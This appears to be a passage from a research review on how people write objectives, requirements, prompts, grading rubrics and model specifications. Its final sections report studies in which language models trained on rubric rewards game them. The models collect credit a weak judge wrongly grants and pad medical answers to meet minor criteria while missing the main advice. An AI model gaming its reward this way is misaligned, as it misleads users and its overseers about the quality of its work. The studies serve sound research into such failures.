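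To measure how well people find faults, an experimenter has to know how many there are. Schneider, Tsai and Martin (1992), in *An experimental study of fault detection in user requirements documents*, planted a known number in a document and gave it to nine independent teams. In a real document nobody knows the total, but researchers can estimate it from the overlap between inspectors. Suppose one inspector finds 20 faults, another finds 15, and 10 are the same. The second inspector found half of the first one's faults, so the 15 are probably about half of all the faults:

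$$\frac{20 \times 15}{10} = 30$$

Together the two inspectors found 25 faults, which leaves about five undetected. The estimate is too low if some faults are much easier to find than others, because both inspectors will then tend to find the easy ones. Panko's spreadsheet inspections suggest that faults usually do differ this much in difficulty.

Practitioners complain most about omissions. In 2016, the NaPiRE survey asked people from 226 companies in ten countries to choose, from a list of 21 common problems, the five most common where they worked. *Naming the Pain in Requirements Engineering* (Méndez Fernández, Wagner and colleagues, 2017) reports that nearly half chose incomplete or hidden requirements, more than chose any other problem. If everyone had chosen at random, each problem would have got about 24%. The result shows that many companies regard missing requirements as one of their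 main problems, but not how many requirements are missing from a typical document.

Some omissions begin in conversations with customers. *Requirements Elicitation Follow-Up Question Generation* (2025) lists mistakes that interviewers make, such as failing to draw out the customer's unstated assumptions or consider alternatives, and letting unclear or contradictory answers pass. A customer may never mention that the parcel has to stay dry, because it seems too obvious.

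### Slips, lapses and mistakes

Walia and Carver drew on 149 papers to classify the errors behind such faults. *Development of a Human Error Taxonomy for Software Requirements* (Anu, Hu and colleagues, 2018) later introduced a new classification, the Human Error Taxonomy, based on a scheme by the psychologist James Reason. In Reason's scheme, as *Revisiting the Panko-Halverson Taxonomy of Spreadsheet Errors* (2008) explains, an error is a mistake if the person's plan was wrong, however well they carried it out. If the plan was right, the error is a slip when it happens in the action itself, such as typing, and a lapse when it happens in the person's head, usually because they forgot something.

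The delivery robot's requirements could suffer from all three:

- **Slip:** The engineer wants the robot to wait five minutes at the door and types "50."
- **Lapse:** A customer mentions that the elevator in her building often breaks down. The engineer means to add a requirement about stairs and forgets.
- **Mistake:** The engineer assumes that somebody is always at home during the day, so the document does not mention empty houses.

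The lapse and the mistake both cause an omission in the document. Better notes would have prevented the lapse, but an engineer with the wrong assumption can take perfect notes and still leave out empty houses. A misconception about how rewards work is also a mistake in Reason's sense.

People are especially likely to forget a step that comes after the main task is done, like taking a bank card back from the machine. *Human Error Management in Requirements Engineering* (Mahaju, Carver and Bradshaw, 2023) describes a programming contest in which Huang gave 55 students a task with a small extra step at the end, and 23 of them (42%) left it out. A homeowner who writes a rule to turn on a light but none to turn it off may be making this kind of error. A reward designer who adds a shaping potential but forgets to set it to zero where the run ends may be making it too.

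### Looking for causes instead of faults

Inspectors often work through a checklist of fault types. Lanubile and colleagues instead proposed error abstraction, in which inspectors work out what thinking produced the faults they have found and then look for other faults with the same cause. An inspector who notices that the robot's requirements do not mention empty houses might conclude that the author assumed somebody was always at home. The inspector would then check whether the requirements for signatures and for parcels that have to stay cold rest on the same assumption.

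The method would also suit rewards. Someone who finds that a designer rewarded a robot at every step it was at the door, instead of once for reaching it, could check whether the designer had treated other events as states.

*Using a Cognitive Psychology Perspective on Errors to Improve Requirements Quality* (Anu, Walia and colleagues, 2016) reports a controlled study in which inspectors who used the Human Error Taxonomy with error abstraction detected faults better than inspectors who used a fault-based method. *Effectiveness of Human Error Taxonomy during Requirements Inspection* (Anu, Walia and colleagues) found that inspectors who used this taxonomy found faults more effectively and more quickly than those who used Walia and Carver's older one.

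These results are encouraging, but largely the same researchers developed and tested the taxonomy, and at least one of their other studies took place in a classroom. Error abstraction also has inspectors examine the document a second time. Some of the gain could come from that extra time, so a fair comparison must give the checklist group a second look too. In a later controlled study, Anu, Walia and colleagues looked for the steps inspectors find hardest and concluded that the method needs better training and tools.

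Knowing about errors might also help people avoid making them. In one study with the older taxonomy, participants who found more errors while inspecting a document made fewer when they later wrote requirements. But careful people would probably do better at both, with or without a taxonomy.

### What the word "requirement" does to a design

A document can mislead its readers about how firm its contents are, even if it has no faults. In *Requirements Framing Affects Design Creativity*, Mohanani, Turhan and Ralph (2019) gave postgraduate students a list of 25 features for a health and fitness app and an hour to sketch a design. Some students received the list as ideas ("the system might measure calorie intake") and others as requirements ("the system shall measure calorie intake"). In a second experiment, the requirements also came in five levels of priority. Judges who did not know which list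 a student had used scored each design from 1 to 5.

| Participants | The list was called | Originality | Practicality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 students in the UK | Ideas | 3.43 | 2.52 |
| | Requirements | 2.67 | 3.48 |
| 34 students in Finland | Ideas | 3.06 | 1.94 |
| | Prioritized requirements | 2.06 | 3.12 |

All four differences are statistically significant. Judging by the scores in the first experiment, if we drew one design at random from each group, the one based on ideas would be more original about 66% of the time, less original about 16% of the time, and tied otherwise. This is a big effect for a change of wording, although its true size is uncertain because there were so few students.

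Mohanani and colleagues suspect that the word "requirement" makes people treat the problem as largely solved, so they stop questioning doubtful items. Students who were given the list as requirements rated it as more important, but their ratings did not significantly predict how original their designs were. The experiments included no clearly wrong features, so they can't show whether people accept a bad item more readily when it is called a requirement, which is what matters most for objectives. Many practitioners start from a reward that someone else wrote, and it would be useful to know whether they would find more faults in it if it were called a first guess.

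### Many biases, few tested remedies

*Cognitive Biases in Software Engineering* (Mohanani, Salman and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 65 articles published from 1990 to 2016 and found 37 cognitive biases (systematic errors of judgment), including framing. The most often discussed were anchoring, or sticking too closely to a first number or idea (26 articles), confirmation bias (23) and overconfidence (16). Some of the findings resemble those about rewards. Software testers tend to run more tests that show a program working than tests that could make it fail, much like Wason's students with their number triples. Programming expertise seemed to make no difference to this habit in one study, but people trained in logical reasoning were less prone to it in another.

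The articles proposed remedies for only six of the 37 biases, and none had strong evidence that its remedy worked. The review is a decade old, but it suggests that for a long time researchers found biases much easier to demonstrate than to reduce.

It is also hard to tell how much damage the biases do. *Automatic Bias Detection in Source Code Review* (2025) describes a later field study in which Chattopadhyay and colleagues watched ten developers at a startup for an hour each. About 70% of the actions that the developers had to undo, redo or discard involved a bias. To know whether biases cause wasted work, we would also need to know what share of the actions the developers kept involved a bias.

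The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff listed several ways to deal with a bias: warn people about it, tell them which way it usually pushes them, give them personal feedback, train them at length, or change the task itself. According to Mohanani and colleagues, the first three rarely work and the fourth can be very expensive. (Panko's warning about failure rates, which helped a little at best, is close to the second.) Some software teams change the task when they estimate how long a job will take. Everyone chooses a number privately, then they all reveal their numbers at once, so nobody can anchor on the first number spoken.

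Mahaju and colleagues give an older example from the first two years of World War II, when pilots had more than 2,000 accidents because they mistook the flap control for the landing gear control. The two had the same shape and sat next to each other, and even well-trained pilots confused them. Accidents became less common after engineers redesigned the controls. A similar fix for rewards might be software that makes the designer choose between "reward once" and "reward at every step" for each bonus, which could stop people from confusing events with states even if they never learn the difference.

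Mahaju and colleagues sorted the remedies that requirements engineers reported using. More than half of the remedies changed the process, 23% changed the environment and 21% tried to change people. Most practitioners therefore seem to be choosing sensible remedies, though the survey answers do not show which ones reduced errors.

### Choosing what to predict

Teams that build machine learning systems make a similar decision when they pick a target, the quantity the system learns to predict. Their data often doesn't include what they care about, so they use a proxy, something measurable that stands in for it.

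In the best-known case, US health systems used a commercial algorithm to select patients for a program of extra care. The program was for patients with the greatest health needs, but the algorithm predicted how much their care would cost. Care for sick people costs more on average, but less was spent on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the algorithm gave Black patients lower scores.

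Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) measured the effect in *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations*. At the score where patients automatically qualified for the program, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. If equally sick patients had been equally likely to qualify, the share of Black patients among those selected would have been 46.5% instead of 17.7%.

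The algorithm predicted costs well, so the problem was the objective, not the training. Obermeyer and colleagues confirmed this by training new models on the same data with different targets. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the target was cost and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions.

In Walia and Carver's terms, this study established the fault but not the error behind it. The developers may have believed that cost was a good measure of need, slipped into surrogation, or used cost because it was already in the data. Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, came closer to identifying this kind of error by watching a company's data science team at work. The team kept renegotiating what problem it was solving, and its members rarely asked explicitly what was fair. If other teams work this way, some bad proxies come from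 a series of small compromises, and there may be no single moment when anybody chose the wrong target.

### Do developers' choices cause incidents at work?

De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents*, tried to measure how much harm such choices do. They used a language model to pick out workplace cases from a public database of AI incidents and matched 214 of them to job tasks. They also asked 202 workers what an AI system for each task should be like, using 12 pairs of opposite traits such as practical and imaginative. They then used the model to judge whether the system in each incident had shown a trait that workers did not want, and whether the incident would have happened without it. By this test, unwanted traits caused 179 of the incidents (84%).

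De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues asked 197 developers about the same tasks to decide who was responsible for each mismatch. If the developers preferred the trait that had caused trouble, the researchers attributed the mismatch to developers. They report the share of such cases as 74%, although their counts (293 of 378) give 78%.

Both percentages are probably too high. The developers in the survey had not built the systems in the incidents, so their answers show what developers tend to prefer rather than what the people who built those systems decided. The most common mismatch was a "basic" system where workers wanted a "precise" one, and almost any wrong answer from an AI system could count as that mismatch. The researchers classed legal tools that invented court cases as too imaginative, though presumably no developer wanted them to do this. The researchers also did not compare these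 systems with ones that caused no incidents, which may have had the same unwanted traits about as often.

The individual cases are more informative. Amazon used an automated system to dismiss delivery drivers, based mainly on punctuality, and it penalized them for delays caused by traffic, weather or difficult routes. A driver who sets out late and one who gets stuck behind an accident look the same in such data, just as a healthy patient and a sick one with poor access to care can have the same medical bills. A team can look for this fault before training by listing what else could change the measure it plans to use.

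## How do people write criteria and instructions for language models?

Language models take instructions in ordinary English, so people can tell them what to do without adding up rewards or learning temporal logic. This removes notation errors, but people can still forget requirements, check too few cases, or find out what they want only after seeing the model's output.

Most of the evidence concerns prompts (the instructions given to a model) or criteria for grading a model's answers. The main experiments did not train a model on what participants wrote, so their findings apply to fine-tuning only if people make the same errors when they write rubrics or guidelines for raters. Omissions are likely to recur, because a requirement nobody thought of will be missing from a rubric as well as from a prompt. Errors of wording are less likely to recur, because they depend on how a particular model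 responds to a prompt.

### Judging a prompt by one conversation

Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *Why Johnny Can’t Prompt*, asked people who were not AI experts to improve a chatbot that talks a cook through a recipe. According to *Community Perspective*, a page by Schmidt Sciences, which helped fund the study, four participants were professional programmers, three were amateurs and three had little or no programming experience. The software they used supported systematic testing, but they mostly tried things as they occurred to them. The research blog Chuniversiteit reports that most declared success after the chatbot behaved correctly once, and gave up on an approach after one or two failures.

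A single conversation is weak evidence of whether a prompt works, because a model's answers vary. A prompt that works in 80% of conversations will usually pass a single check, even though it will fail one user in five. It would pass ten checks in a row only about 11% of the time. Testing once can also lead someone to reject a fairly good prompt, which would happen with this one a fifth of the time.

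Participants also expected the chatbot to take instructions as a person would. They preferred to tell it what to do rather than show it examples, although examples often help a lot. People who trained virtual dogs made a similar assumption when they treated rewards as messages. The assumption is more accurate for language models, and has probably become more so since 2023 as models have improved at following plain instructions, but generalizing from one conversation is still just as risky.

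Ten people are too few to show how common these errors are. A larger study, *How Beginning Programmers and Code LLMs (Mis)read Each Other* (Nguyen, Babe and colleagues, 2024), found that 120 beginning programmers struggled both to write prompts for code and to edit them when the code was wrong. *Substance Beats Style* (Lucchetti, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether beginners struggle because they lack the technical vocabulary or because they don't realize how much information the model needs. The evidence favored the second explanation. The information in a prompt predicted whether it worked, and many students got stuck making trivial edits.

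### Practice at stating requirements

If missing information is the main problem, practice at supplying it should help. Ma, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *What Should We Engineer in Prompts?*, ran a randomized experiment with 30 novices. Before and after 40 minutes of training, each novice saw examples of a working application, such as a travel advisor or a tic-tac-toe game, and wrote a prompt to reproduce it. The applications were different each time.

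Half of the participants practiced only stating requirements. A chatbot compared what they wrote with an expert's list and gave hints about anything missing or wrong. For a vague requirement, it could also show a program built on a deliberate misreading of it. For example, if someone wrote only that keys should move the pieces in Tetris, the pieces might move upward. The other half watched a 20-minute tutorial on writing prompts and then practiced on the same two applications with ChatGPT.

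Ma and colleagues scored each prompt by averaging the share of the expert's requirements that it stated correctly and the share of the desired features that appeared in the model's output.

| | Requirement training | Ordinary prompt practice |
|---|---|---|
| Score before training | 21.9% | 24.8% |
| Gain after training | 19.1 points | 0.7 points |
| Gain when a newer model, o3-mini, ran the same prompts | 23 points | 2 points |
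| People who changed a requirement when revising their prompt | 8 of 15 | 2 of 15 |

This is a large difference for such short training, and an automatic prompt-rewriting tool did not make up for it. After the tool rewrote the second group's final prompts, the group's gain was still only 7.3 points. The tool sometimes added common requirements, such as a message for a tied game, but never unusual ones, such as crossing out the winning cells.

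Some of the gain may come from effort, because the group with requirement training spent 19 minutes on the final test, while the others spent 14. The test also closely matched the training. In both, people could find the requirements in examples, so the experiment measured whether they write down requirements they have been shown. Most did this badly at first, like the spreadsheet builders who left out numbers given in their instructions. Someone writing a new rubric also has to work out what the requirements are, and can't get them from an existing chatbot.

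Better requirements were associated with better outputs. The rank correlation between the two halves of the score was 0.71 with GPT-4o and 0.80 with o3-mini. Some of this correlation arises because both halves count items from the same list, but the results still suggest that careful requirements are more useful with more capable models.

Omissions were associated with worse outputs (a correlation of −0.49), while incorrect requirements were not (0.05). However, the study had little chance of detecting any harm from incorrect requirements, because participants averaged only about 0.6 of them, compared with 4.4 omissions. The training reduced omissions from 5.6 to 3.2 per person, but incorrect requirements rose slightly, from 0.5 to 0.7.

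This training would help with fine-tuning only if people who learned the habit for telling a model what to do also used it when telling a judge what to check. This is plausible, since both tasks involve listing requirements, but Ma and colleagues did not test it.

### What models do with missing requirements

A prompt is underspecified if it leaves out something essential, so that several inconsistent behaviors would comply with it. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, measured how models fill such gaps. They collected 20 plausible requirements for each of three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and describing products. They wrote prompts that each stated ten of the 20 and checked the models' answers against the full list.

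In 41.1% of cases, a model met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. That share was 70.7% for requirements about format, but only 22.9% for requirements that apply only in certain situations, such as warning travelers about the weather. It was 65.2% for requirements taken from developers' own prompts, so developers seem to spend much of their effort writing instructions for what the model would have done anyway.

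A model's guesses about unstated requirements can get worse when the model is updated. When a newer version replaced an older one, performance fell by more than 20% on 5.9% of unstated requirements, nearly twice the rate for stated ones. One update to GPT-4o made it 48% less likely to write answers that were easy to skim.

Stating every requirement in one prompt can make a model less likely to meet each one. When each prompt stated only one requirement, the models met 98.7% of them, but with 19 in the same prompt, GPT-4o met 85.0% and a smaller Llama model 79.7%. If the requirements were independent, an answer would meet all 19 about 78% of the time at a rate of 98.7% each, but only about 5% of the time at 85%. These models are now old, and current ones can probably handle longer lists.

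Two automatic methods for choosing or rephrasing the requirements stated in a prompt raised the average score by 4.8%, and one also shortened the prompts by more than 40%. Both methods score answers against every requirement, including those the prompt doesn't state. They can therefore leave out a requirement that the model meets by default, but they can't add one that nobody has thought of.

Yang and colleagues studied models rather than people, so their percentages do not measure how often developers leave out something important. Their results do show why developers may not notice an omission: the model's default often fills the gap, so the prompt looks complete until the model changes. Fine-tuning changes a model more than a routine update does, and responses earn no credit for meeting a criterion missing from the rubric, so a model may lose a good default during training.

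### EvalGen and criteria drift

People who write grading criteria have a further difficulty, which is that they may not know their criteria until they have graded something. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, found this while testing EvalGen, a tool for building automatic checks of a model's answers. It works as follows:

1. The user asks a language model to suggest criteria, writes some by hand, or starts by grading at least five answers.
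2. The user edits the list of criteria and chooses whether code or another language model should check each one. Code suits a word limit, for example, and a model suits tone.
3. GPT-4 writes several candidate checks for each criterion, and EvalGen runs them on all the answers.
4. While this is happening, the user grades answers with a thumbs up or a thumbs down.
5. For each criterion, EvalGen keeps the check that agrees best with the user's grades.
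6. A report card shows how well the chosen checks agree with the grades, and the user can then run them on every answer.

EvalGen measures agreement with two numbers. Coverage, $c$, is the share of bad answers that the checks reject, and the false failure rate, $f$, is the share of good answers that they reject. The overall score is high only if $c$ is high and $f$ is low:

$$\frac{2c(1-f)}{c + (1-f)}$$

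Shankar and colleagues first compared EvalGen with SPADE, a system that chooses the criteria without human help. On 100 product descriptions, 49 of them bad, EvalGen's four checks caught 73% of the bad ones and SPADE's nine caught 49%. Both systems rejected 39% of the good ones. On 84 summaries of medical calls, the two did equally well, catching only a third of the bad summaries, though EvalGen needed three checks and SPADE five. Involving people in choosing the criteria therefore helped, but the resulting checks would make a poor reward, because in the product task they would penalize about 20 of the 51 good descriptions and accept about 13 of the 49 bad ones.

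Nine practitioners who had built products with language models then used EvalGen for up to 40 minutes each, thinking aloud. Their task was to check whether a model had correctly picked out up to three well-known people or things from each of 100 tweets. Seven began with the criteria and two began by grading. Eight were pleased with the suggested criteria, but one who had not graded first said everyone should have to look at 20 examples before choosing criteria.

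Participants needed criteria to grade answers, but they changed those criteria as they graded, which Shankar and colleagues called criteria drift. Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad answer, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them, for example, at first rejected any answer that included something other than a proper noun, but later wanted to accept answers in which most of the items were proper nouns. One participant twice marked an answer as bad only to be consistent with earlier grades.

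Some disagreements showed up only when people saw the resulting check. Everyone wanted answers without hashtags, but one participant meant that if a tweet said "#Nike," the model should not list Nike at all, and another meant that it should list Nike without the symbol. Both got the same code, which looked for the symbol and so was right only for the second participant. When asked whether the checks matched their grades, the nine participants gave ratings from 1 to 6 on a seven-point scale, with a median of 4.

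Shankar and colleagues doubt that the criteria would have settled with more time, because people were adapting them to the answers they saw, and new answers keep arriving. They compare this to teachers who adjust a grading rubric as they see what students get wrong. But most participants were working on a task they had been given, and they might have had firmer views about their own products. Forty minutes is also too short to show whether the criteria would settle.

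If drift continues, it is a bigger problem for fine-tuning than for evaluation, because training changes the model's answers. Criteria that fit the early answers may not fit later ones, so developers would have to pause training, grade new answers and revise the rubric. This assumes that developers now finalize their criteria before training starts, which the study did not examine.

### Learning or overfitting?

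Drift could be a good sign, because people may be discovering requirements that they had all along. But they could also be overfitting to the few answers they have seen, as reward designers can overfit to one algorithm. For example, changing a criterion from "all" proper nouns to "most" might correct a rule that was too strict, or it might lower the standard to what the model could do.

In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) raised this question with data they first published in 2024. They interviewed five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten lay people who had used such services. Each participant wrote criteria for answers to three prompts, such as a request for diet advice from someone with Crohn's disease. They then read three answers to each prompt and added or revised criteria. Five language models did the same.

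Before seeing any answers, the experts wrote criteria based on their professional knowledge. One dietitian, for example, wanted recommended cereals to have less than 20% of the daily value of added sugar. Lay people cared more about layout and plain language. The models' criteria mostly restated the prompt.

Some of the criteria people added after reading the answers seem to reflect learning. One dietitian ruled out the paleo diet and carb cycling after seeing an answer that recommended them. Other additions look more like overfitting. After one answer opened by saying that a cereal was a poor choice, a dietitian wrote a criterion that answers should say so right away. Before reading any answers, the dietitians had written no criteria about whether answers were easy to understand. Afterward, they added or revised an average of 4.2 each. All three groups moved toward features that the answers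 happened to have.

The models did this most. Their new criteria described what the answers contained, whereas people also wrote criteria about what was missing or wrong. In one case, a model's criterion called for answers to explain how refined grains relate to the glycemic index, but a dietitian wanted them not to mention the index at all.

The study didn't test the criteria on new answers, so it can't show how much of the drift was overfitting. It also had no group that revised its criteria without seeing answers, so some of the additions may come from having 15 more minutes to think. A better test would show two groups of experts different answers to the same prompt, then ask a third group, who had seen neither set, which of the new criteria they endorse. The third group should endorse only the criteria that are real discoveries, not those that merely fit one set of answers.

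Szymanski and colleagues propose writing criteria in stages. Experts would write theirs before seeing any answers, then review them carefully for errors and omissions. Lay people would comment on clarity while trying the product, and models would draft only basic checks, also in advance. Nobody has tested this workflow. It seems to conflict with the preference of the EvalGen participant who wanted to see 20 examples first, but a developer can write criteria in advance and still revise them after seeing answers. The developer would save the first list and record every later change with the answer that prompted it.

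*LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) offers a form for such records, based on a review of the evaluation literature. In it, people who use a language model as a judge would state what their criteria miss, how they validated them, and whether they changed them after tuning the judge. Readers could then at least see whether the criteria had changed.

### Contradictions and vague passages in model specifications

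AI companies' constitutions, also called model specifications, shape training, unlike the prompts and criteria in the experiments above. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for conflicts within these documents and places where they give too little guidance.

Researchers started with a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, drew 150,000 random pairs, and had language models write requests in which the two values conflicted. In one, a user wants a paragraph promising the board that moving to the cloud will definitely cut costs by 50%, with no caveats. The models also wrote versions of each request that favored one value or the other. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI then answered the requests, and another model scored each answer from 0 (strongly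 against a value) to 6 (strongly for it).

Disagreement was the standard deviation of the twelve models' scores on whichever of the two values divided them more. A standard deviation of 1.5 counted as high, equivalent to six models scoring 1 and six scoring 4. Of 300,000 varied requests, over 220,000 produced significant disagreement between at least two models, and over 70,000 divided most of the models. The requests were designed to force a choice, so these figures do not describe ordinary use.

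Zhang and colleagues used OpenAI's specification, which they describe as the only detailed one public at the time, to test whether disagreement points to faults in the text. Three models judged by majority vote whether answers from five OpenAI models complied with it. The table shows how often the judges flagged an answer as breaking the specification or as unclear.

| 1,000 requests drawn from | At least one of five models flagged | All five flagged |
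|---|---|---|
| All requests | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| Those that divided all twelve models | 60.7% | 3.6% |
| Those that divided the five OpenAI models | 82.1% | 5.1% |

The last column is more informative than the middle one. When five models behave very differently, at least one is likely to break a rule, but if five different answers all break the specification, perhaps no answer can satisfy it. All five answers broke it on 9.7% of the requests that divided the OpenAI models most.

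Some of these cases come from real contradictions in the specification. It tells models to assume users mean well but also restricts dangerous information. When a request could come from a researcher or from someone who means harm, both helping and refusing break a rule. But all five models can also fail a case because of their training. All five refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, although the specification tells them to present views from across the spectrum of opinion.

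In other cases, the specification required too little. When a user wanted to build a weapon for self-defense, all the models refused, as the specification required, but only some also suggested safer ways to protect oneself. Most people would prefer a refusal with such suggestions, but the specification gave no reason to rank it higher.

The three judges often disagreed about what the text meant. Each pair gave the same verdict on 68% to 77% of answers, and overall agreement was 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In one case, a parent asked for a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change. One judge accepted the answer because everything in it was true, and another rejected it because leaving out established science made it inaccurate. Both are reasonable readings of a rule about being factual.

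*Mind the Gap* (2026) explains that when principles conflict or leave gaps, annotators and algorithms have to rank answers without clear guidance, so their rankings determine part of the training objective. When two models judged 5,000 answers, Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% and o3 flagged 35.5%. A developer who used Claude 4 Sonnet to turn the specification into a reward would penalize over a third more answers than one who used o3 with the same text.

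It is still unclear how much of the models' disagreement comes from the specifications. The twelve models also differ in size and training, and Claude 4 Opus had an extra safety filter that blocked harmless questions about biology. To isolate the effect of the specifications, a company would have to rewrite one vague passage, train otherwise identical models on the old and new versions, and see whether the models trained on the new version disagree less.

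## What happens when a language model is trained on a faulty rubric or test?

Some researchers have trained models on rubrics and then checked the models' answers in other ways. In medicine especially, the rubric score often kept rising while the answers got worse.

### From a rubric to a reward

Rubric-based reinforcement learning usually works as follows:

1. A person or a language model writes a list of criteria for each prompt and gives each criterion a weight.
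2. The model in training writes several answers to the prompt, often 8 or 16.
3. A judge model decides which criteria each answer meets.
4. A program adds up the weights of those criteria and divides by the total weight.
5. The training algorithm compares each answer's reward with the average for that prompt. It makes above-average answers more likely and below-average ones less likely.

If all the weights are positive, the reward is

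$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $s_k$ is 1 if the judge considers it met and 0 if not. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, note that yes-or-no criteria like these are easy to combine but coarse.

Suppose a patient describes crushing chest pain. A short answer plainly tells them to call an ambulance, sit down and rest. A long answer also tells them to rest and discusses causes, risk factors and a follow-up visit, but never mentions an ambulance.

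| Criterion | Weight | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says to call an ambulance now | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Says to sit down and rest | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Avoids jargon | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Lists possible causes | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Lists risk factors | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Suggests a follow-up visit | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Reward | | 9/15 = 0.60 | 10/15 = 0.67 |

The average reward is 0.63, so training makes the long answer more likely. Raising the weight of the ambulance criterion to 7 would put the short answer ahead by 11 points to 10, but one extra criterion about diet would put the long answer back in front.

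The judge can also make things worse if it accepts "see your doctor soon" as advice to call an ambulance, because the long answer then gets full marks.

### Judge error and rubric omission

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the judge's errors from omissions in the rubric. They trained a small open model on medical and science questions, using either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). Three frontier models from different companies, not used in the training, served as a reference panel.

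To measure judge error, the panel graded the same answers against the same rubrics. The measure, calculated every 25 training steps, covered only the criteria for which the model had just started to earn credit. It was the share of that credit that all three panel members rejected.

| | Weak judge | Stronger judge |
|---|---|---|
| Medical | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| Science | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

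Late in training with the weak judge, then, the model mostly learned how to get credit it had not earned. The figures for the stronger judge are less certain, because some of its apparent errors may be the panel's. That judge agreed with medical and science experts about as well as the panel members did.

Some judge errors start with the person or model that wrote the rubric. In 36% of the cases that Mahmoud and colleagues classified, the criterion asked for several things and the judge gave credit for only some of them. Splitting such criteria into separate ones should reduce these errors.

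Vague wording in a rubric can also lead a judge to credit answers that don't do what the rubric's writer intended. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) describes a patient who asks how often to have checkups after a stent procedure. The rubric requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The answer says only that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge gives credit anyway. This mistake is more likely when the criterion says "considers the patient's location" than when it says "asks for the patient's location."

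Fan and Yoon also took 1,000 answers that had each earned credit for a criterion and had another model delete everything that met that criterion. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases and GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. If the deletions were complete, both figures should have been close to zero.

To look for omissions, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the original model with the one trained under the stronger judge. Panel judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the medical prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they did not see it. On seven-point scales, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

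Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the rubrics left out too much of what makes an answer bad. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something carried 90.2% of the weight, while those that reward it for being correct or for avoiding something carried 8.6%. Listing facts that an answer should mention is much easier than listing all the ways it could mislead or ramble.

The 78.4% depends partly on the judges' instructions. Even without the rubric, the judges were told to score conciseness and relevance, and to put a short, accurate answer above a long list with several errors. This standard is sensible, but it favors the original model, whose answers were much shorter.

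### Does adding up the points cause the damage?

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) later found the same reversal but explained it differently. It attributes much of the damage to adding up scores across criteria, because a model can then make up for missing the main point by meeting minor criteria, as in the chest-pain example.

The paper used a language model to score medical answers in two ways, both based on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by doctors. Coverage is the score on the detailed rubric for each conversation. Appropriateness is the score on a separate set of criteria that doctors agreed on, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly.

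The researchers then trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, with several versions of the reward:

| Reward used in training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum, different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Same criteria in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |

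Training with the ordinary weighted sum raised coverage by about five points but cut appropriateness by more than half. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever," the trained model replied with 10,900 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria for that case. When the scoring model compared answers without a rubric, it chose the original model's answer in 66% of medical comparisons, and a second judge from another company did so in 94%.

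Grouping the criteria helped, whereas shortening answers and changing the weights hardly did. An answer gets credit for a group only if it meets every criterion in it. In the chest-pain example, if the first three criteria form one group and the last three another, the short answer still gets 9/15, but the long one fails the first group and gets only 6/15.

Grouping recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points lost in appropriateness, or about a third. Asking for one overall score recovered slightly more, but it is a less clean test because the judge can also mark an answer down for faults outside the rubric.

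Adding up therefore seems to explain a substantial part of the damage in medicine, but probably not most of it. The paper suggests that some of the remaining loss occurs because the reward still adds up the groups. But appropriateness was only 36.9 even when the researchers put all the criteria into a single group, which left nothing to add up. Something else must account for most of the other 17 points, and omissions and judge errors are the obvious candidates.

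A further test found both faults in the same rubrics. The researchers edited the original model's answers to 300 medical cases and watched how the reward changed:

- Naming an item from the checklist without discussing it raised the weighted sum by 7.3 points. With grouped criteria, it earned nothing.
- Recommending a needless, risky test barely changed the weighted sum, because no criterion forbade it. This is an omission.
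- Deleting the most important advice cost 0.9 points with the weighted sum and 0.8 with groups. Merely rephrasing an answer changed the reward by about one point.

The last result is awkward for the paper's explanation, because grouping was supposed to make the main point matter more.

Results in other fields also suggest that a weighted sum is not harmful everywhere. It lowered appropriateness by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in general dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in writing. In science, grouping the original criteria recovered at most 3.2 points.

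Researchers could separate the two explanations by training four models on the same prompts with the same judge. Two would use a weighted sum and two would use groups, and one model in each pair would also be penalized for faults that the rubric leaves out. The penalties should help even with a weighted sum if omission is the main cause, and grouping should help even without penalties if adding up is the main cause.

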